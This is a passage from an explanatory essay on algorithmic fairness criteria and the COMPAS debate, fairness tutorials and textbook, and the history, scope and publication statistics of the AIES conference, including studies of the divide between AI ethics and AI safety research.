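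Northpointe and ProPublica were also addressing different people's concerns. A judge needs to know what a high score means, which is what sufficiency covers. Separation covers the chance of being wrongly rated high-risk, which matters to a defendant who will not reoffend. Northpointe's reply therefore did not refute ProPublica's complaint. But the unequal error rates do not show that the program treated race as a reason for a higher score, since different base rates alone can produce them.

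### How strict is the conflict?

Later researchers have studied what happens when a system satisfies the criteria only partly. In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett (2025) measured how far a system departs from each criterion. They defined deviation from separation as how much information a person's group gives about the prediction once the true outcome is known, and deviation from sufficiency as how much it gives about the outcome once the prediction is known. A deviation of zero means that the criterion holds exactly.

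They proved that if the data reveal each person's group, the best achievable combinations form a smooth trade-off, so an organisation can choose a compromise instead of one extreme. As a rough illustration from the lending example, if the lender could halve the false positive rate in group b to 5% without turning away more good borrowers, precision there would rise from 67% to 80%. The gap in precision would shrink from 22 percentage points to 9, but a 5-point gap in false positive rates would appear.

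Benger and Ligett also found that full sufficiency may be impossible when the data do not fully reveal each person's group. An organisation that deletes race from its records may therefore make its scores less fair by this standard.

Turning a score that satisfies sufficiency into a yes-or-no decision can break sufficiency. Suppose everyone above the cut-off has a 90% chance of repaying in one group and a 60% chance in another. Each score is accurate, but accepted applicants in the two groups repay at different rates. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, give a method for finding the best decision rule that satisfies sufficiency or, among the rules that do, the one closest to separation. The rule may treat the groups differently and decide some cases at random.

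Another way to avoid the conflict between the criteria is to apply them at different stages. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) cites work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who showed when a score can be accurate for each group while the decisions based on it have equal error rates. None of these approaches removes the underlying trade-off. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that data altered to be fairer can keep predictive information only in proportion to the unfairness that remains, and that the trade-off worsens as the difference in base rates grows.

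### Causality: the same numbers from different causes

All three criteria are "observational", in Hardt's term. Anyone who knows how often each combination of group, outcome and decision occurs can check them. If these three variables have two possible values each, eight numbers are enough. But those numbers do not show how the differences between groups arose.

Suppose 100 men and 100 equally qualified women apply to a company. It considers 80 of the men for engineering jobs and 20 for design jobs, and 20 of the women for engineering jobs and 80 for design jobs. It hires half of the engineering candidates and a tenth of the design candidates, regardless of sex. In all, it hires 42 men and 18 women.

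In one version of the story, applicants choose the department themselves, and in another, the personnel office assigns them by sex. The company's records are identical in both versions, so any observational criterion gives the same result. To tell them apart, one has to ask what would happen if something changed. If a woman wrote "male" on her form, her chances would stay the same in the first version but rise from 18% to 42% in the second.

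The first version resembles a real case, Berkeley's graduate admissions in 1973. The graduate school admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, yet most departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Concluding that admissions were fair requires assuming that applicants chose their departments freely and that the university was not responsible for those choices.

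A causal diagram does not settle that question. Lee and colleagues compare Berkeley with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which an employer required a high school diploma. Race affected who had a diploma, and the diploma affected who was hired, much as sex had affected the choice of department at Berkeley. The US Supreme Court nevertheless ruled against the employer, because a diploma was not needed to do the jobs. Ameisen and colleagues similarly concluded from the tutorial that causal inference is another tool for analysing discrimination, but that ready-made solutions are rare.

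### Measurement: arrests and crimes

Ameisen and colleagues found perhaps the most interesting point in the tutorial to be that measurements are models. Nobody can measure intelligence or trustworthiness directly, so people use IQ tests and credit scores, which have built-in assumptions.

Crime data have the same problem. A program such as COMPAS is supposed to predict crime, but ProPublica and Northpointe could only compare its scores with records of new charges or arrests. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 residents, 100 of whom use illegal drugs. The police patrol one neighbourhood heavily and arrest 30 of its drug users, but only 10 in the other. A model trained on arrests would rate residents of the heavily patrolled neighbourhood three times as risky. Checking the model against arrest records would confirm its scores, even though drug use is the same in both places.

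If the police then used the model to plan patrols, they would make even more arrests in the first neighbourhood, and the new data would seem to support the prediction. Kristian Lum and William Isaac described such a feedback loop in Oakland, California. Drug use was fairly uniform across the city, but arrests were concentrated in neighbourhoods with more minority residents.

Measurement also affects the conflict between independence, separation and sufficiency. These criteria clash only when base rates differ, and in the invented neighbourhoods the true base rates are equal and the recorded difference comes entirely from policing. It is impossible to tell from the court data alone how much of the recorded difference in Broward County has the same origin. So before choosing between separation and sufficiency, one has to ask whether the recorded outcome is good enough to use. The textbook suggests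 that if people cannot agree on an adequate outcome to predict, the right decision may be not to use machine learning.

### Other fairness tutorials

Sara Hajian, Francesco Bonchi and Carlos Castillo had given a tutorial on the same subject in 2016, a year before Barocas and Hardt, at the large data-mining conference KDD. Their tutorial put more emphasis on techniques, covering methods for finding discrimination in data and for building models that avoid it.

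Narayanan, who had co-organised DAT, taught "21 fairness definitions and their politics" at the first FAT* conference in February 2018. He argued that the definitions reflect different values, and that choosing among them is political as well as technical.

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel were more critical at the machine-learning conference ICML that July. In the abstract of *Defining and Designing Fair Algorithms*, they wrote that nearly all prominent definitions of fairness have "subtle shortcomings" that can do serious harm if a designer treats the definitions as objectives. The related paper *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) applies this criticism both to rules that exclude protected characteristics and to rules about error rates. A group's error rates depend partly on how many of its members are close to the cut-off, so error rates can differ between groups even when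 a lender treats equally risky people alike.

This is a good argument against forcing error rates to be equal, but a weaker one against measuring them. Barocas and Hardt later defended error rates as something to measure. A lender that has to report a high error rate for one group has a reason to collect better data about that group.

A year after Barocas and Hardt's tutorial, Joshua Kroll, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan taught one at the same conference (NeurIPS, December 2018) on common pitfalls in studying the human side of machine learning. Both tutorials covered the limits of purely technical work.

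### From the tutorial to a textbook

In autumn 2017 Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan were each teaching a course on fairness in machine learning, at Cornell, Berkeley and Princeton respectively. They combined their notes into a book, *Fairness and machine learning*, which MIT Press published in 2023. The full text is free online. *About the book* also mentions the tutorials at NIPS and FAT* as part of the book's history.

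The book goes beyond the tutorial's three perspectives, with chapters on American anti-discrimination law, tests for discrimination, datasets, and discrimination in society more broadly. An early chapter discusses when automated decisions are legitimate, a question that comes before any comparison of groups.

The authors warn that technologists and businesses may prefer a narrow view of ethics because it lets them make technical fixes and avoid questions about power and accountability. Their example is face recognition, where equal accuracy for all races is valuable but does not settle whether anyone should use the technology in public spaces.

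Narayanan goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), where he calls writing the book "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment" and argues that the fairness movement has done little to prevent harm. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, he says, it would still be debatable whether a court should detain people for crimes they have not committed.

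His main example is hiring software, which could satisfy a fairness criterion and still be useless. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent researchers test whether its product can predict job performance. One video-interview program gave the same candidate a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

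Narayanan credits the movement with some successes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a biased résumé screener and changes to Facebook's ad targeting. He considers statistical criteria useful for diagnosis, but not as conditions a system must satisfy. He would prefer researchers to study the whole organisation that uses an algorithm, including whether people can appeal against its decisions. His criticism applies more to the three criteria than to the rest of the 2017 tutorial, since asking what an arrest record measures already involves studying the police as well as the algorithm.

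## AIES: one conference for all the ethical and social questions of AI

Barocas and Hardt wanted machine-learning researchers to think more broadly about fairness. The founders of AIES began with a wider set of concerns, and fairness was only one of them.

### Why two AI societies founded a conference

AIES belongs to two scientific societies: the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the largest general conferences on AI, and SIGAI, the ACM's special interest group on AI. They announced the conference in September 2017, in ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* (2017).

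The founders named four concerns: value alignment, data bias and data policy, regulation, and job losses. Value alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people value, which may differ from the goal its designers wrote down. The founders argued that addressing these concerns would require many disciplines, including philosophy, economics, sociology, psychology, law, history and politics as well as computer science.

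Software that screens job applicants is an example of why one discipline may not be enough. A computer scientist can measure whether the software favours men, but a lawyer has to say whether that is legal, and an economist can study what happens to the recruiters it replaces.

The call for papers listed 12 topics, one of which was fairness and transparency. Two others, "human-level AI" and "controlling AI", show how far the founders' interests extended beyond those of FAT/ML.

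The founders also tried to suit disciplines with different publishing habits. Authors could choose to publish only a one-page abstract in the proceedings, with a link to the full paper, much like the non-archival option at FAT*. This option was open even to work already published in a journal or at another archival conference. Final versions were due after the conference so that authors could use what they learned in the discussions.

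### New Orleans, February 2018

AIES first met in New Orleans on 1–3 February 2018, three weeks before the first FAT*. It shared a hotel with AAAI's main conference, which began on 2 February, according to ACM SIGAI's *AAAI-18* (2018). The organisers chose this timing to highlight the overlap between the two meetings, and AAAI helped with the logistics. More than 300 people registered and the event sold out, according to *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018), a retrospective in SIGAI's newsletter.

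Each of the four programme chairs was responsible for one area:

- Jason Furman of Harvard University, for AI and jobs
- Gary Marchant of Arizona State University, for AI and law
- Huw Price of Cambridge University, for AI and philosophy
- Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padova, for AI itself

Three of the four programme chairs represented subjects outside computing, compared with one of the six tracks at the first FAT*. These chairs recruit reviewers and help decide which papers to accept, so philosophers and economists had more influence than they would have had as guests at a computing conference.

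### Growth and independence

AIES received about as many submissions in 2023 as in 2019, but the number then tripled by 2025. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the official figures in the 2025 programme guide (AIES, 2025).

| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Programme committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 162 | 61 | 38% | 44 |
| 2019 | 220 | 70 | 32% | 88 |
| 2020 | 211 | 71 | 34% | 80 |
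| 2021 | 278 | 106 | 38% | 93 |
| 2022 | 235 | 79 | 34% | 163 |
| 2023 | 237 | 68 | 29% | 139 |
| 2024 | 468 | 150 | 32% | 219 |
| 2025 | 748 | 238 | 32% | 690 |

Elsewhere in the guide, the programme chairs give the number of 2018 papers as 57. The 2025 submission figure excludes a handful of papers that the chairs rejected without review.

The general chairs called the 2025 selection the most competitive so far, but the table shows a lower acceptance rate in 2023 and the same rate in 2019. The committee grew even faster than the number of papers. If every paper had three reviewers, each committee member would have had about 11 papers to read in 2018 and about three in 2025.

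The 2025 programme chairs wrote that AIES had grown from a small gathering beside the AAAI meeting into an "independent conference". It probably separated in 2021, when it met online on 19–21 May. In 2020 it had still met in February, close to the usual time of the AAAI meeting. It has since moved to October, with meetings in San Jose in 2024, Madrid in 2025 and Malmö, Sweden, on 12–14 October 2026.

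AIES is now separate from the AAAI meeting but still closely tied to AAAI. The ACM published the early proceedings, and AAAI Press has published them since the 2024 edition, the first in AAAI's *Archives*. AAAI's staff handle much of the organisation, and AAAI calls AIES one of its flagship conferences on the registration page. The ACM's name remains in the official title, and its rules on authorship and peer review are still among the conference's policies, but the heading of the 2026 call for papers mentions only AAAI.

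There appear to be no official submission figures for 2026 yet. The AAAI (2026) proceedings run to at least four issues and more than 2,400 pages, compared with 2,944 pages in the three main issues of the 2025 proceedings, so the conference has not shrunk much, if at all.

### What AIES covers now

By 2026 the list of topics had grown from 12 to 30, under five headings. The call for papers (AIES, 2026) placed more emphasis than the founders had on power, on who controls AI, and on what happens after an organisation starts using it. It also invited work on the environmental harms of AI and on people's refusal to use it. The list no longer includes "human-level AI", but it does include value alignment and "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check.

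The programme was closer to FAccT's usual subjects than this list might suggest. The six paper sessions, as Smith (2026), in *What’s on the programme at #AIES2026?*, lists them, covered:

- bias and discrimination
- work and education
- law, regulation and accountability
- health and care
- auditing and evaluation
- generative AI and human vulnerability

No session was devoted to alignment. Two of the keynote speakers discussed governance, one from a human rights perspective and the other from that of the Nordic public sector. The panel treated AI governance as a matter of geopolitics. The 2025 programme was similarly varied, with sessions on mitigating bias, the workplace, risk management and creating datasets, and a round table on teaching AI ethics.

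Researchers from the fairness field also publish at AIES. Robert Williamson, who shared a best-paper award at the first FAT*, co-wrote a paper on accuracy as a legal standard in the AAAI (2026) proceedings. Carlos Castillo, who had taught the 2016 fairness tutorial at KDD, co-wrote one on arbitrary predictions of reoffending. *No More Plaudits for Algorithm Audits*, by Alicia DeVrio and David Gray Widder, appears in the same proceedings, so outside audits, DAT's subject, now have critics as well as supporters within the field.

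The 2026 awards also covered several subjects. Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, interviewed the winners of one best-paper award. Covert dialect bias is prejudice a model shows in response to a person's dialect, even if nobody mentions the person's race or origin. Another award went to Timo Freiesleben for work on contestability, people's ability to challenge an algorithm's decision, according to MCML's *Best Paper Award at AIES 2026 for Work on Algorithmic Contestability* (2026). He and his two co-authors argue that explaining a decision is not enough to make it contestable.

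### Value alignment at AIES

Much alignment research is about how to make a system follow its developer's intentions. Several AIES contributors have instead asked whose intentions or values should count. A 2025 discussion session was titled "Alignment with Whom?".

The question arises even in ordinary training. Developers often ask people to compare two answers from a model, then train the model to maximise a score based on the comparisons. If three of five people prefer a blunt answer and two prefer a gentle one, the score will favour blunt answers, and the minority's reasons will not affect the result, however good they are. A paper by Majid Ghasemi and Mark Crowley in the 2026 proceedings is about moving from such single-number rewards to social deliberation.

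Benjamin Lange's *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, which won the 2026 award for law and policy, takes a legal approach. MCML's *Best Paper Award at AIES 2026 for Benjamin Lange* (2026) summarises the argument. People use AI assistants for advice, learning, emotional support and companionship. Most discussions of these relationships cover only the user and the assistant. Lange adds the developer, who controls how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and how strongly it encourages people to keep using it.

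A fiduciary, such as a trustee or lawyer, must act in another person's interest because that person depends on them. Lange argues that developers of long-term assistants are in a similar position. He proposes the four classic fiduciary duties (loyalty, care, good faith and candour) as standards for alignment and links each to a risk that users face.

Suppose a company finds that its companion program earns more if it discourages lonely users from ending a conversation. The program would be aligned with the company's goal, and users might even rate it highly. Under a duty of loyalty, the company would still be at fault if it put its own revenue ahead of the users' interests. But a lawyer usually serves a few clients whose interests are fairly clear, whereas a developer may have millions of users who want different things, so someone would still have to decide what counts as a user's interest.

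This is the kind of work the founders had hoped for. It applies ideas from law and business ethics to a problem from computer science, and it leads to rules for institutions as well as for software.

### AIES and FAccT compared

The two conferences are now close in size. In 2025 AIES reviewed 748 papers and FAccT received 812 submissions.

| | AIES | FAccT |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All ethical and social questions of AI, including alignment and control | Fairness, accountability and transparency, with many topics and methods but no purely hypothetical problems |
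| Parent bodies | AAAI and ACM | ACM; independent in 2018 |
| Publisher | AAAI Press since 2024, previously ACM | ACM since 2019 |
| Latest official acceptance rate | 32% (2025) | 33% (2026) |
| Abstract-only publication | Yes, since the first call | Yes, since the first call |

At AIES, authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. Authors choose a subject area when they register a paper, about a week before the deadline, so that the chairs can adjust the committee to the papers they expect. Reviewing across disciplines is difficult for FAccT's chairs too. Authors may add a page on ethical considerations, their own background or possible harm from their work. They may use language models to edit their text, but not to write it.

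Like FAccT, AIES holds archival and non-archival papers to the same standard, but it has become stricter about earlier publication. The 2026 organisers no longer accepted papers that a journal or archival conference had already published or accepted, even as abstracts. Papers under review at a journal could be submitted under the non-archival option. At least one author of every accepted paper had to present it in person, which could be a greater obstacle than the publication rules for researchers who cannot get a visa or afford to travel.

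AIES, like FAT*, has had support from the technology industry since its first year. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by technology companies, paid for the $1,000 best-paper prize at the first AIES. AIES's *Sponsorship Opportunities* for 2026 listed four levels, from $5,000 to $30,000, and the top two included a table where sponsors could promote their organisations. The organisers said they needed the money to keep registration fees low and to award student scholarships. This is a reasonable way to include poorer participants, but companies whose products the papers criticise may be paying for part of the event.

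### What researchers found in the two conferences' papers

Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, examined the first four years of both conferences, 2018 to 2021. They collected all 535 papers and analysed 526. For each one, they read the abstract, the introduction and the conclusion or discussion, and they scored it on three questions:

- Does it deal with a concrete application or with people's actual experience?
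- How far does it consider groups that AI harms or threatens?
- If it considers such groups, does it name them?

Two people independently scored 91% of the papers. Their agreement was very high, with Cohen's kappa between 0.91 and 0.93. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Birhane and colleagues concluded that most papers had commendable goals but treated harm to marginalised groups superficially. They particularly criticised abstraction, such as presenting fairness as a number in a table without discussing the people whom a wrong decision affects. They also warned that philosophical ethics can drift towards hypothetical questions, such as threats from superintelligence, and away from harm that is already happening. As an example of existing harm, they described a Kansas City police computer system dating from the 1960s. It used arrest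 records and local crime figures to help decide where to send officers, and it led to heavier surveillance of Black residents.

The scorers' high agreement shows that they applied their scheme consistently, but not that every paper ought to score well on it. A mathematical proof about error rates may help people in many settings without naming any of them. The researchers could also have missed relevant discussion in the middle of a paper. AIES accepted 308 papers in those years by its own count and probably supplied more than half of the sample, so the criticism was not mainly about FAccT.

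From 2022 to 2025, AIES alone accepted another 535 papers, as many as both conferences together had published in the period that Birhane and colleagues studied, so their study is now historical. The 2026 organisers particularly encouraged work on real deployments and asked authors to connect ethical claims to concrete settings. This is close to what Birhane and colleagues recommended, although there is no evidence that their study was the reason.

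Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, study the division between AI ethics and AI safety research. They describe ethics researchers as mostly concerned with present harms and bias, and safety researchers as mostly concerned with control, deception and the survival of humanity. They began with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 at 12 conferences, including AIES and FAccT. They selected the relevant ones using keyword lists and then a language model, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

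They labelled a paper "pure safety" if it matched only safety keywords, "pure ethics" if it matched only ethics keywords, and "mixed" if it matched both. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed, and the rest divided almost equally between safety and ethics. The researchers then labelled authors in the same way and looked at who wrote papers with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between them. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within a community rose to 89.7%.

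Part of this result follows from the method. Authors get their labels from their papers, so people who write together tend to get the same label. Two researchers whose only two papers are joint work on safety, for example, will count as a collaboration within the safety community. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions that had randomly shuffled labels, but this does not correct for the problem, because shuffling also breaks the link between co-authorship and labels. Also, 51% of the authors with at least two papers were mixed, so many researchers publish on both subjects or use the vocabulary of both, even if few papers combine them. The division is probably real, but the 83.1% figure may exaggerate it.

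### Should one conference cover everything?

The best argument for a broad conference is that researchers in separate communities may work on the same problem without noticing. Roytburg and Miller give two examples. Ethics researchers study transparency and safety researchers study interpretability, but both want to know why a model produces a given output. Accountability and scalable oversight both concern how people can reliably supervise complex systems. Roytburg and Miller recommend shared research programmes and venues, and AIES has been broad enough to serve as such a venue since 2018.

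AIES has not closed the gap between safety and ethics, but that is weak evidence against broad conferences. It accepted 712 papers from 2020 to 2025, less than 1% of the number Roytburg and Miller started with. A conference that small could hardly have changed how the whole field collaborates. The pooled figures also don't show whether authors at AIES combine safety and ethics more often than authors at FAccT.

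Supporters of a narrower focus worry that a broad conference might crowd out some work. Some critics of AI safety research argue that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI is already harming. FAccT guards against this by excluding hypothetical problems, and Birhane and colleagues' concern about abstract ethics gives that policy some support. But they found the same shallow treatment in papers from both FAccT and AIES, so the exclusion alone does not make researchers pay attention to the people affected. The exclusion is also becoming harder to apply. For example, the 2026 AIES proceedings include a paper about AI agents flooding government services, which is a question of both control and access to public services.

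Engineers have a different reason to prefer specialised meetings. Some find ethics researchers' recommendations, such as calls for justice or inclusivity, too vague to build into a system. At a technical conference, reviewers can insist on a method that others can implement.

At least one broad conference seems useful, as long as the specialised ones continue. The benefit depends on the conference bringing the communities together, and the AIES programme leaves some doubt about whether it does. Alignment and control have been in its calls for papers from the beginning, yet most of the 2026 sessions would have fitted easily into FAccT. If safety researchers mostly publish elsewhere, the AIES audience will be much narrower than the range of topics in its calls.
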